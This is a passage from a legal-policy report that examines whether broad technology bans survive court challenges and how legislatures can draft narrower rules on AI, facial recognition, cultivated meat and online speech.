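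A researcher also cannot assume that the 175 unchallenged laws are valid. Some may be unconstitutional but affect only people who cannot afford to sue. Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, asked American internet users whether they would legally challenge a notice about something they had posted if they thought the notice was mistaken. Only 34 percent said they would. Among the others, 81 percent gave the cost as a reason. Challenging a statute in court would usually cost even more than challenging such a notice.

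A theory by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, which Winkler discusses, makes win rates even harder to interpret. They argued that people settle or drop the easy cases, so only close ones reach a decision, and plaintiffs should win about half of those whatever the legal rule. If that were true of constitutional lawsuits, courts could become much stricter about broad bans without changing the failure rate, because legislatures and challengers would adjust. However, challengers in Winkler's data won 70 percent of the time, and most research on the theory concerns private disputes. The theory still shows why a stable failure rate does not prove that the law has stayed the same.

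### Who counts the challenges to state AI laws?

Pamela Chestek runs AI Challenge Watch, a website that tracks lawsuits over state AI regulation and records the legal arguments and rulings in each case. Such records are hard to turn into a failure rate because the result depends on the date of the count. Minnesota's nudification ban would have counted as still standing in September 2026 and as a failure in October, although no court had ruled on whether it was constitutional.

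Winkler avoided this problem by leaving out preliminary injunctions. Excluding them from a count of recent AI laws would leave very few laws. Even the six recent state laws on AI content and online services that courts blocked or struck down are weak evidence that breadth causes failure, because only three are known to have lost on free speech grounds.

Records of online child-safety cases have similar problems. NetChoice publishes timelines of its own lawsuits, which cover only the laws it chose to challenge. A count made in September 2026 would have included the Florida and Georgia injunctions that the Eleventh Circuit lifted in October.

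### How do people read a broad rule?

Experiments can avoid the selection problem because the researcher chooses which rules people see. Many build on a 1958 debate between the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller about a rule banning vehicles from a park. Hart thought the words plainly covered an ordinary car, even if people might argue about roller skates. Fuller asked whether the rule would forbid mounting a Second World War truck on a pedestal as a memorial. He thought nobody could answer without considering the rule's purpose.

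In one experiment, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant that banned dogs after a customer's dog had run around barking. Almost everyone asked about another badly behaved dog said that it broke the rule, compared with 48 percent for a guide dog and only 7 percent for a goldfish. Readers may disagree about whether a law has an unwritten exception even when its wording is as clear as "dog", so their disagreement does not prove that the law is badly worded.

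A second experiment tested whether people judge violations by a rule's wording or by its purpose. Two hundred volunteers, about half of them with legal training, considered rules on shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping in a station and phones in a classroom. Some cases broke only the wording, such as wearing brand-new shoes in a house where the owner wanted clean floors. Others defeated only the purpose, such as walking in with muddy bare feet. Participants found a violation in about 62 percent of the cases that broke only the wording and 22 percent of those that defeated only the purpose. Legal training did not change the pattern.

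This suggests that many people would read the example ban literally. A patient who speaks in a synthetic copy of his own voice harms nobody but may well conclude that he is breaking the law.

People's answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. In another experiment with 364 people, participants again read the rules literally when they also had to judge whether the person deserved blame. Without that question, they were about equally likely to find a violation in the harmless and the harmful cases. People may judge rule-breaking more narrowly and literally when they can express moral disapproval separately.

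Two other studies also found that readers consider more than the words. In *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*, participants compared pairs of possible vehicles. Some chose which was the better example of a vehicle, some chose which was the worse violation of a "no vehicles in the park" sign, and some chose which was the bigger nuisance. Both the wording and the intention behind the rule influenced their answers. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse tested 4,500 people in the United States and a sample of law students on the principles that judges use to interpret statutes. Their results suggest that ordinary readers also limit sweeping words such as "all" or "any" to what is relevant in context.

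These experiments are better evidence about how people decide whether a rule applies to them, which happens before a court rules. None of them shows that courts strike down broad rules more often. A judge can protect the patient by interpreting the rule narrowly, but this helps the patient only if he hears about that interpretation or guesses it.

### How much lawful activity do people give up?

Judges often assume that a broad law has a chilling effect, but they seldom have figures. In March 2014, Penney surveyed 1,212 American internet users and asked how they would react to several imaginary situations. One was a vaguely worded law that made it a crime to intend to harass or intimidate another person online. The table also includes government surveillance and a legal notice sent to the participant personally.

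| Situation | Less likely to speak or write about certain topics online | More careful about what they say online |
|---|---|---|
| Vague cyberbullying law | 39% | 69% |
| Government surveillance | 62% | 78% |
| Personal legal notice | 75% | 81% |

The law had a weaker effect than a direct threat, and 47 percent of respondents said the law would not change how much they spoke. A threat against one person may also affect others, since 76 percent said they would be more careful if a friend posted about receiving a legal notice.

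A restriction may also encourage some people to speak. Penney found signs that a cyberbullying law could make women more willing to share things they had created, perhaps because they would expect less abuse. A ban's full effect on speech therefore includes any speech it encourages as well as the lawful speech it prevents. A ban on fake sexual images could also encourage speech if fear of such images keeps some women from posting photographs.

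The survey is limited evidence about breadth because none of the situations involved a clear, narrow law. It cannot show how much of the 39 percent was due to the vague wording and how much to the threat of punishment. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning comedians to read either the example ban or a rule against deceptive imitation, then asking whether they would publish a parody.

People may also predict their own behavior badly. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on topics that raised privacy concerns fell after June 2013, when news broke of mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Because the study measured what people did, it gives better evidence than a survey would that fear of official attention can reduce lawful reading. But those readers were reacting to surveillance, so the study does not show how many a broad ban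 would have deterred.

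## What happened where broad bans stayed in force

Many broad bans stay in force because they do not restrict any right that courts specially protect. US courts specially protect free speech, for example, but not the sale of a particular food or bottle. They usually judge bans on ordinary products by rational-basis review, the easiest test for a law to pass.

The Supreme Court said in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) that a court applying this test must uphold an economic law if it can think of any facts that would make the law reasonable, even if legislators had a different reason in mind. Legislators may rely on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data", and the challenger has to rule out every possible justification.

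Minnesota banned the sale of milk in throwaway plastic bottles but allowed cardboard cartons. A trial judge found that the ban would not help the environment and that its real purpose was to help local dairy and pulpwood businesses. The Supreme Court upheld it anyway in *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery* (1981), because legislators could rationally have believed that the ban would reduce waste.

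Challengers occasionally win. Louisiana allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets, which stopped a group of monks from selling the wooden ones they made. The Fifth Circuit struck down the rule in *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013). It held that protecting an industry from competition is not by itself a legitimate purpose, and it found no other plausible reason for the rule.

### Why have bans on cultivated meat survived so far?

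Companies grow cultivated meat from animal cells in tanks. Florida banned its manufacture and sale in 2024, and eight states now restrict it, according to RFD News' *Alternative Protein Laws Keep Changing Across Farm States* (2026). Selling it in Florida is a misdemeanor, and a restaurant that does so can lose its permit and be fined up to $5,000 per violation.

These are broad bans on a product that federal regulators allow. The Food and Drug Administration told the California company Upside Foods that it had "no questions" about the safety of its chicken, and the Department of Agriculture inspects its plant. *Meat Is Dead* (Mortazavi 2026) attributes the bans largely to economic protectionism and partly to cultural anxieties.

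Even so, Upside has based its lawsuits on two arguments about the limits of state power, not on the claim that the bans are irrational. Florida's policymakers called the product experimental, and a court could accept caution about a new food as a reason for a ban, whether or not the food is dangerous.

The first is preemption. A federal poultry law stops states from adding their own requirements for ingredients or for the premises, facilities and operations of inspected plants. Upside argued that Florida's ban on its chicken imposed both kinds of requirement. In March 2026 the Eleventh Circuit rejected that argument in *Upside Foods Inc v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services* (Brasher, 2026) and left the ban in force. The court called the law a "pure product ban" because it does not regulate how Upside makes anything, according to the National Agricultural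 Law Center's *Eleventh Circuit Takes Up Florida's Ban on Cell-Cultured Meat* (2026).

Florida's ban on lab-grown meat survived partly because it was so broad. Simpson (2026), in *Lab-Grown Meat Meets the Supremacy Clause*, contrasts it with a California law that regulated how slaughterhouses handled pigs that could not walk. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the California rules, although they restricted much less than a ban on pork would have. Other appeals courts have upheld state bans on horsemeat and foie gras against similar preemption arguments.

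Upside's second argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, which stops states from discriminating against out-of-state business or burdening it too heavily. This claim is still before the Florida trial court and could be harder for the state to answer. If Upside proves discrimination, Florida must pass what Judge Mark Walker called "rigorous scrutiny" (Neeley, 2026, *Florida Lab Meat Ban Survives Appeal*) by showing that the ban serves a legitimate local purpose that no nondiscriminatory measure could serve. No company makes cultivated meat in Florida, so the dispute may depend on whether the ban protects the state's ranchers from an out-of-state competitor.

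A similar case is under way in Texas, which has banned sales until September 2027. The Institute for Justice's *Plaintiffs-Appellants' Opening Brief* (2026), written for Upside and the salmon company Wildtype, argues that no Texas official cited evidence of a health risk. In January 2026 a trial judge dismissed Upside's preemption claims but let the companies' Commerce Clause claim go ahead. He refused to suspend the ban in the meantime because the companies had little business in Texas to lose, and he did not decide whether the Commerce Clause claim was likely to succeed. The companies have appealed to the Fifth Circuit.

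Whether a court blocks a rule depends heavily on the right at stake. Texas can forbid the sale of cultivated salmon for now, but a court in the same federal district blocked a state rule that required food manufacturers to print a warning on products containing any of 44 ingredients. The National Agricultural Law Center (2026) reports that the court blocked the rule because it probably violated the manufacturers' free speech.

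South Dakota's governor vetoed a permanent ban on cultivated meat and then signed a five-year moratorium that began in July 2026, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *S.D. Governor Signs Lab-Grown Meat Moratorium*. The state's cattlemen's association said a short pause eased its worries about "costly litigation", as quoted in Green Queen's *South Dakota Becomes Eighth US State to Ban Cultivated Meat*. The moratorium may have little effect on consumers. A scientist at the Good Food Institute, which promotes cultivated meat, told the reporter Meghan O'Brien that he didn't expect supermarkets to sell it nationwide within five years.

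### Bans on a government's own use

A government can ban its own use of a tool even more easily. The Constitution protects people from the government, and a police department has no constitutional right to use software that its city council has forbidden. The company that sells the software loses a customer, but it has no right to a government contract. Legislators routinely decide which weapons, vehicles and databases officials may use.

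In May 2019, San Francisco banned its departments from using facial recognition. Two months later, Oakland became the third US city to pass such a ban. Even *Don't ban new technologies; experiment with them carefully* (Muldoon, 2019) says San Francisco's rule "may well be sensible", because citizens can decide that the state should not track their every move.

San Francisco's ban was legally safe, but it covered more than the city had intended. Many city employees carried iPhones, which can unlock by recognizing the owner's face, and the ordinance made no exception for these phones. In December 2019 the city amended it. Departments may now acquire a device with built-in facial recognition if they critically need its other features and have no good alternative, but employees still have to unlock their phones with a passcode.

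The ban also did not stop police from asking other agencies to run face searches. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had requested at least five such searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, which had passed a similar ban, obtained at least 13 searches from a neighboring department.

Virginia dropped its near-ban on police facial recognition after one year. From July 2021, local police could not buy or use the technology unless the state legislature specifically authorized it. In 2022 the legislature replaced that rule with a list of permitted uses, such as identifying a crime suspect, a missing person or a body. The software must have scored at least 98 percent accuracy in a federal evaluation, and police may not arrest someone based on a match alone. The law also forbids police from using it to track people in public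 in real time.

Virginia's change shows that legislators can revise a ban quickly without a court order. The ban had not necessarily failed, since effective police lobbying can also persuade legislators to revise a ban.

If the example ban applied only to state agencies, it would probably stay in force too. But a state hospital could no longer give a patient a synthetic copy of his own voice, and the legislature would need an amendment like San Francisco's.

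### FOSTA survived, but platforms had already removed lawful material

FOSTA, a 2018 federal law against online sex trafficking, made it a crime to run a website "with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person". It also removed some of websites' protection against lawsuits over their users' posts. The law shows what can happen while companies wait for a court to interpret broad wording, although it did not ban a technology.

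Craigslist closed its personals section in March 2018, within days of the Senate vote on FOSTA. Most personal ads had nothing to do with trafficking, but the company said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Craigslist also stopped Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist, from advertising on the site, where he had found most of his clients. He joined the Woodhull Freedom Foundation, a sexual freedom group, in challenging the law as vague and overbroad.

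The D.C. Circuit upheld FOSTA in *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States* (2023) by reading "promote or facilitate" narrowly, to mean aiding and abetting prostitution. The Supreme Court had similarly narrowed "encourage or induce" in *Hansen* a few weeks earlier. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, website operators may argue for legalizing sex work or publish safety advice for sex workers. But the ruling came five years after Craigslist closed its personals section, and it did not require platforms to restore what they had removed.

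The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in June 2021 that prosecutors had brought only one case under the crime FOSTA created. They had often succeeded with older laws against racketeering and money laundering. The FBI had seized Backpage, the largest site for sex advertisements, days before the president signed FOSTA. The auditors found that other sites then moved abroad, which made it harder for police to gather evidence.

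The low number of prosecutions does not prove that FOSTA failed, because a law that deters people also produces few cases. Counting prosecutions would miss most of the law's effect, since the legal threat alone was enough to change what Craigslist published.

Minnesota's ban on nudification tools had a similarly early effect. By September 2026, before any judge had considered whether the ban was constitutional, xAI had disabled the function in Grok for users in the state. It also reported that it was moderating over 10 percent more image-editing requests from Minnesota (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*). xAI's terms already prohibited nudifying real people, so the prospect of penalties apparently prompted the changes. The figure does not show how many of the additional blocked requests were for lawful pictures.

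### The case for bright lines

Supporters of broad bans accept that the bans stop some harmless activity but think they are still worthwhile, partly because a simple prohibition is easier to enforce. An investigator who enforces the example ban has to prove only that a recording imitates a real person and that AI produced it. Under a rule against deceptive imitation, she must also prove that it deceived someone or was likely to. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow of Harvard argued that a precise rule takes more work to write, but a flexible standard takes more work each time somebody applies it, so precise rules tend to be better for conduct that happens often.

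Supporters also argue that people exploit exceptions. If a narrow rule permits facial recognition for serious crimes, officials may stretch the definition of "serious" or ignore the safeguards. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that 15 US police departments had arrested people after a facial recognition match without any independent evidence against them. Most of the departments had policies that forbade this.

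Law professor Woodrow Hartzog and philosopher Evan Selinger applied these arguments to surveillance in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018). They wrote that people cannot easily hide or replace their faces, and that governments already hold huge collections of photographs, such as driving licence records. Once police connect those collections to street cameras, they can identify people cheaply and secretly. Hartzog and Selinger expect rules on consent or warrants to make the problem worse by making the technology seem respectable and encouraging agencies to install it. They thought society would depend on the system by the time abuses became obvious, so they want a complete ban that covers companies as well as police.

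*Bring on the Technology Bans* (Toyama, 2019) argues more broadly that most new digital products solve minor annoyances, so delaying them does little harm. Their makers have money and can outlast activists and news coverage, and a ban would force them to win permission before selling their products. Toyama also thinks that digital tools are harder to recall than nuclear weapons. Only eight or nine countries have built nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and large factories, whereas hacking tools from the US National Security Agency have leaked and are now available to anyone online. Toyama does not ask for permanent or absolute bans, so his proposal is closer to South Dakota's moratorium than to Florida's law.

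His argument about irreversibility is strongest where a technology's release can't be undone but a ban on it is easy to repeal. It is weaker for products such as delivery drones, which a city can ground.

### Should advanced AI need approval before release?

Some proposals apply the argument about irreversibility to advanced AI. A developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, although it can shut down a chatbot that runs on its own computers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. It is one of three major proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, as *Transformer* reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), but none of them is law.

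An approval rule forbids developers from releasing a model until they have shown that it is safe. It is narrower than a permanent ban, particularly if it covers only models above a computing-power threshold, but it still delays the release of harmless models while the government examines them.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compare such a system with the rules for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. They observe that governments usually act after a disaster, as the United States did when it created its aviation agency after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They fear that society might not recover from a disaster caused by an AI system more capable than people, so a government that waited for such a disaster before acting might not be able to learn from it.

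That disaster has not happened, so a court would have to decide how much evidence of future harm is enough, which depends on the legal test it applies.

| Test | What the government must show | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Rational-basis review | A risk that legislators could reasonably imagine | *Beach Communications* |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A real risk, with substantial evidence for the prediction | *TikTok v. Garland* |
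| Strict scrutiny | Strong evidence that the speech causes the harm | *Brown* |
| Order against publishing information | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm | Pentagon Papers case (1971) |

If releasing a model is not speech, Congress would probably satisfy the first test easily. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers a developer produces in training. The Third Circuit's ruling on files for 3D-printed guns lends some support to this view, but no court has settled the question for AI.

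If releasing a model is speech, a rule requiring approval first is a prior restraint, which blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts dislike prior restraints but allow some licensing systems. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly and carry the burden of proof, and that a judge must promptly review the decision. A rule that let a regulator delay a model indefinitely, or reject it under vague criteria, would be vulnerable to a court challenge.

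An approval system could also help the government prove its case in court, because predictions about a known system are easier to check than predictions about an industry. In a lawsuit over a general ban, the government would have to defend a forecast about AI as a whole. But if it refused to approve one model, it could show the judge what that model did in tests, for example that it helped a tester design a pathogen.

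Mark and Scher also discuss classifying AI research as secret, which would be much harder to defend because it would stop scientists from publishing ideas. At least one court has blocked publication because of a catastrophic but uncertain harm. In 1979 the government asked a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The judge issued the order, reasoning that wrongly allowing the article could contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would only delay publication. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

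### The case against technology-specific bans

Dickinson replies that legislators do not know enough to write such rules. Information about what people will do with a new tool is scattered among its users, and much of it does not exist yet. A statute locks in an early guess, and the agencies that carry it out update their rules slowly. Large companies can also influence the rules and afford to comply, while small ones leave the market. His example is a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to check users' ages. Bluesky, a small platform, stopped serving the state, and its rival Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. Dickinson prefers the general law of fraud, contract and personal injury, which judges can apply to a new tool without waiting for a legislature.

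*As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), from the free-market think tank AEI, argues for technology-neutral rules that punish a killing or an act of discrimination the same way regardless of the tool. It also calls "artificial intelligence" a marketing term and suggests that the definition in Colorado's 2024 law could cover a light switch. That definition would exclude a switch because it required a system to infer how to produce its output, but the broader complaint about vague definitions is fair.

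Muldoon objects that bans keep safer new products from replacing more dangerous old ones. He gives the example of shared electric scooters, which critics in cities around the country wanted to ban. A *Consumer Reports* investigation had found more than 1,500 injuries. Muldoon compares these with 38.5 million rides, or roughly one reported injury per 26,000 rides, and notes that some riders would otherwise have driven cars. He would let people try new products, have courts deal with the early injuries, and regulate once a pattern appears. But he accepts precaution for irreversible harms, such as lead in children's drinking water, so he and Toyama disagree mainly about which technologies risk such harm.

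### How do the two sides compare with the evidence?

Some evidence supports the claim that broad bans are cheap to enforce. Minnesota got a product changed within weeks without collecting a penalty, and Craigslist reacted to FOSTA before it became law. The government saved money, but much of the burden fell on people like Koszyk, who had done nothing wrong.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that bright lines are hard to evade. San Francisco's officers asked other agencies for help, and the sites that FOSTA targeted moved abroad. Both bans were clear about what they prohibited, but people could still get the same service from outside the area where officials enforced them.

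Narrow rules have also failed to prevent police from wrongly using facial recognition matches. These rules were hard to enforce because outsiders seldom learn how detectives chose a suspect. If the software were banned, an auditor could at least check whether a department owns it. That is a good argument for a ban where misuse happens in secret, but it does not apply to a parody that anyone can watch.

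Dickinson's preference for existing law fits federal prosecutors' experience with FOSTA, since they relied mostly on racketeering and money laundering laws. It fits nudification less well, because Minnesota's older laws had not stopped a popular app from producing nudified images. General law also does little about a harm that leaves nobody able to sue.

The evidence for his warning that early rules become permanent is mixed. San Francisco amended its ban in about seven months and Virginia replaced its near-ban in a year, but both laws restricted government agencies, which can ask their own legislators to change the law. Koszyk had to sue and waited five years for the ruling.

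None of these bans dealt with an irreversible catastrophe, so they don't test the strongest argument for requiring approval of AI models before release. They do suggest that an approval rule would be hard to enforce against developers abroad. A large American developer would probably comply, as xAI did in Minnesota, but a foreign developer could publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Congress could punish American companies that used the model, but it could not delete every copy.

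## How to draft a narrower rule

A legislature can narrow a ban by deciding which harm it wants to prevent and then forbidding only the conduct that causes it. The ten steps below are in the order a drafter makes those decisions. They draw on laws that courts have upheld, blocked or never tested, so some of the wording is safer to copy than the rest.

### 1. Name the harm and gather evidence of it

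California's SB 53 of 2025 makes the largest AI developers publish plans for dealing with "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. It also lists the kinds of incident, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. Developers may struggle to estimate this risk, but they know what they have to estimate. California's children's code referred to "materially detrimental" uses of data, which gave businesses much less guidance.

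The evidence should come from everywhere the law will apply. Massachusetts lost its case over abortion clinics partly because it had mostly studied one clinic in Boston. For a rule on cloned voices, a committee could ask banks how much their customers lost, police how many callers used a synthetic voice, and prosecutors how many of those callers they charged. A court that sees no such figures may conclude that the state has not shown a real problem.

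### 2. Check whether existing law covers it

Since 2011, it has been a crime in California to credibly impersonate a real person online or "by other electronic means" in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. A caller who clones a young man's voice to defraud his grandmother fits that description, although legislators wrote the law long before anyone could clone a voice cheaply. In most cases Dickinson would not add a new law, since he thinks legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general".

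The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to "knowingly publish" a fake sexual image of an adult without consent, and it gives platforms 48 hours to remove one after a valid request. It does not forbid someone to make such an image and keep it, so a state that wants to add to the federal law could restrict making them. If the real problem is that police cannot trace the people who publish these images, money for investigators may help more than another statute.

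This step keeps a legislature from passing a broad ban to fill a narrow gap. It also produces the record a court will ask for when it considers whether the law is narrowly tailored.

### 3. Check legal authority and preemption

Careful wording cannot save a law that the legislature had no power to pass, as Montana found when it tried to ban TikTok. SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". Such a clause can preserve most of a statute if a small part of it conflicts with federal law. It would have done little for Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, because the conflict concerned the companies that the state wanted to stop.

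A drafter can sometimes avoid a conflict with Section 230, the federal statute a court used to strike down California's AB 2655, by regulating someone other than the platform. Section 230 protects a platform from liability for what its users post, but it does not protect the users themselves. It is less clear whether it protects an AI company whose model produced a posted picture.

### 4. Choose the target

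A rule can forbid a tool, its output, a particular use of it, or an act regardless of the tool used. Crootof and Ard cite the scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley's advice to "regulate verbs, not nouns". This is a sensible default because a verb such as "defraud" describes the harm, unlike a noun such as "robot". A legislature has a stronger reason to regulate the tool itself if the harm is serious, the users are hard to find, and the tool has few lawful uses.

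Even then, a ban need not forbid research. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent. Its preamble says the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. Companies may build an image model but may not put it on the market without safeguards. The word "develop" in the example ban has no such limit, so it would cover an experiment that a student runs only on her own laptop.

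### Should the rule name the technology?

Crootof and Ard disagree with the many lawyers who assume that a technology-neutral rule, which forbids an act or result whatever the tool, is always better because it lasts longer. They place rules on a spectrum. In their example, a park could forbid AK-47s, guns, weapons, or any activity that might hurt other people. A rule against hurting people will cover weapons that nobody has invented yet, but visitors may not know whether it covers a frisbee.

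A technology-neutral rule can still be precise. For example, a town can forbid any noise above 50 decibels at night, which leaves little to argue about even though the rule names no machine. A rule can also name a technology and still be vague, as when a town tells people to "exercise courtesy" with leaf blowers without specifying what conduct it forbids. Drafters should therefore decide separately whether to name the technology and how exact to make the rule.

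Neutral rules work best in these situations:

- The harm is the same whatever tool causes it, as with fraud.
- Experts cannot agree on what the technology is, or engineers keep changing it.
- The legislature cares about a result and can let engineers decide how to reach it. Rwanda, for example, set safety requirements for drones and let companies choose how to meet them.

Neutral rules have drawbacks too. They give prosecutors and judges more power to decide what the law covers, and they may contain hidden assumptions about technology. For example, a rule requiring trucks to stop regularly so their drivers can sleep makes no sense for a driverless truck.

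A rule that names the technology is often better for criminal law, because people facing prison need to know exactly what is illegal. It also suits a tool with its own dangers, which is why regulators write separate emission rules for motorcycles and tractors. Crootof and Ard also cite the law professor Paul Ohm, who sees an advantage in how quickly such rules become outdated. A law about telephones stops mattering when people move to the internet, so an early mistake may do less damage.

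Some outdated rules stay in force. Crootof and Ard found a New York statute that still required a seat for the elevator operator. Companies can also redesign a product to escape a specific rule, or lobby for one that suits them. In 2013, after intensive lobbying, California created a category for ride-sharing companies with fewer duties than its taxi laws imposed.

For the example ban, these considerations favor a neutral rule on fraud but a more specific rule on sexual images, because older laws against secret photography were written for images taken with a camera.

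### 5. Define it with several required elements

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is a useful model because most of its prohibitions combine several conditions. A system is illegal only if it meets all of them, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, explains. Consider the ban on reading emotions:

1. Somebody markets or uses an AI system.
2. The system infers a person's emotions.
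3. This happens at work or in an educational institution.
4. The purpose is neither medical nor related to safety.

The EU's rule prohibits a call center from using webcams to track whether its employees are angry. It doesn't cover a system that detects tired drivers, because the Bundesnetzagentur treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. A ban on all emotion recognition would also have outlawed therapeutic systems.

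Some parts of Article 5 would be risky to copy in the United States. Its ban on manipulation depends on whether a system "materially" distorts someone's behavior and is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". Those words resemble phrases in California's children's code that the Ninth Circuit found were probably vague. The European Commission has published guidelines with examples, but they do not bind the Court of Justice.

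### The EU's 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes

The 2026 amendment added two practices to the eight that Article 5 already prohibited. One concerns nonconsensual sexual images of identifiable people, and the other child sexual abuse material. The European Commission had not proposed either. The EU's member states and the European Parliament added them during negotiations, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas, 2026). They took effect on December 2, 2026, according to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026).

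The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) forbids a company to market a system that it intended to make such material. It also forbids marketing a system if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical changes and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The text differs in several ways from Minnesota's nudification law, which the Eighth Circuit has suspended.

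| Question | Minnesota | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Does consent make the image lawful? | No | Yes, if it is explicit and informed |
| Can a company with good safeguards be liable? | Yes | Generally not, if it also corrects misuse |
| Does the law cover a bare inner thigh? | Yes | No |
| Is there room for medical uses? | No exception | Yes, with consent or in an emergency |
| Does the law cover the person who asks for the image? | No | Only if the use is professional and deliberate |

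The last row matters because the AI Act does not treat someone who uses a system privately as a "deployer". National criminal law therefore has to cover the man who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph.

The EU's definition still has problems. It covers exposed buttocks and applies even in an absurd setting, as long as the body looks real. A realistic version of xAI's example, two politicians as sumo wrestlers, might therefore be illegal if the politicians didn't consent. Companies may also disagree with regulators about which safeguards are "adequate". The EU calls the ban "closely tailored" in its preamble, but no court has yet decided whether it is.

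### How AB 1064 became too broad

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AB 1064 of 2025, which would have barred companies from offering a child a companion chatbot unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm and putting the child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy. A chatbot that writes its own sentences can foreseeably produce almost anything at least once, so no company could be sure of meeting such a broad test.

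Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because he thought it might lead to a total ban on these products for minors. On the same day he signed SB 243, a narrower law. It requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to software.

Supporters of AB 1064 wanted companies to prevent harm before a child used the product, and several families had blamed chatbots for a child's suicide. The drafters could have kept much of that aim by using the EU's approach, which depends on whether users can reproduce the harm and whether the safeguards are inadequate. Technology companies had also lobbied against the bill, so its wording may not have been the only reason for the veto.

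### Size thresholds

Legislators can also limit a law to large companies or powerful systems. California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

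A number is hard to call vague, and it spares small firms the cost of compliance. But the amount of computing is only a substitute for what a model can do, and the substitute gets worse as algorithms improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued, the requirement would fall to a tenth in about 27 months:

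> 8 months × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

A developer could then use only 10^25 operations to match a model that had just crossed California's line, and SB 53 would not cover the new model. Developers can also improve a model's answers by giving it more computing time after training, which neither figure includes. As chips get cheaper, harmless models may cross the same lines.

Both laws allow some correction. The European Commission can change its threshold or designate a smaller model, and a company above the line can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. In California, a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them. The revenue test also misses a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet.

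A size threshold would do little for the example ban because a fraudster can clone a voice on an ordinary computer.

### 6. Add a state of mind

California's impersonation law applies to someone who acts "knowingly and without consent". This wording protects people who make innocent mistakes and reduces the chilling effect on everyone else. The drafter has to make clear which facts the person must know, because a man may know that he is sharing a picture without knowing that it is fake or that the woman in it objected.

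Legislators can choose which mental state a prosecutor must prove. Requiring intent to defraud protects the most lawful activity, but intent is hard to prove. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that a state must prove at least recklessness before it punishes someone for a threat. The ruling does not settle the standard for synthetic images, but it makes recklessness a safer minimum than "should have known", the phrase in the Arkansas law that a court blocked in 2025.

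### 7. Add exemptions, but not too many

The EU's ban on sexual images does not cover a change that "does not increase the exposure" of someone's body, so a photographer can brighten an existing nude. The companion ban on child abuse material has exceptions for police investigations and for tests of whether a system's safeguards work. Without the second exception, a company might have to break the law to find out whether its product complied.

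If a US law exempts news or sports, a court may treat the law as content-based and apply strict scrutiny, as happened in Arkansas. It is usually safer to write the main prohibition so that it doesn't cover journalists at all. For example, a rule that requires intent to defraud does not need an exemption for comedy.

If the legislature cannot predict which exemptions people will need, it can create a procedure for requesting them. American copyright law bans breaking digital locks, but every three years the government considers new exemptions. Crootof and Ard count exemptions for 14 classes of works, though they note that many scholars think the process protects the public poorly.

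### 8. Record why milder measures would not work

A court that applies strict or intermediate scrutiny will ask what alternatives the state considered. The legislature should record each alternative, the evidence on it, and the reason for rejecting it. The usual alternative to a ban is a disclosure requirement, because it leaves the product on the market. If the law targets fraud by callers who use cloned voices, the legislature should explain in the record that a label would be useless because fraudsters would not attach one.

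Disclosure laws also face constitutional challenges, because they compel a company to speak. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its general sources, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information. xAI sued as the law took effect. On March 4, 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law.

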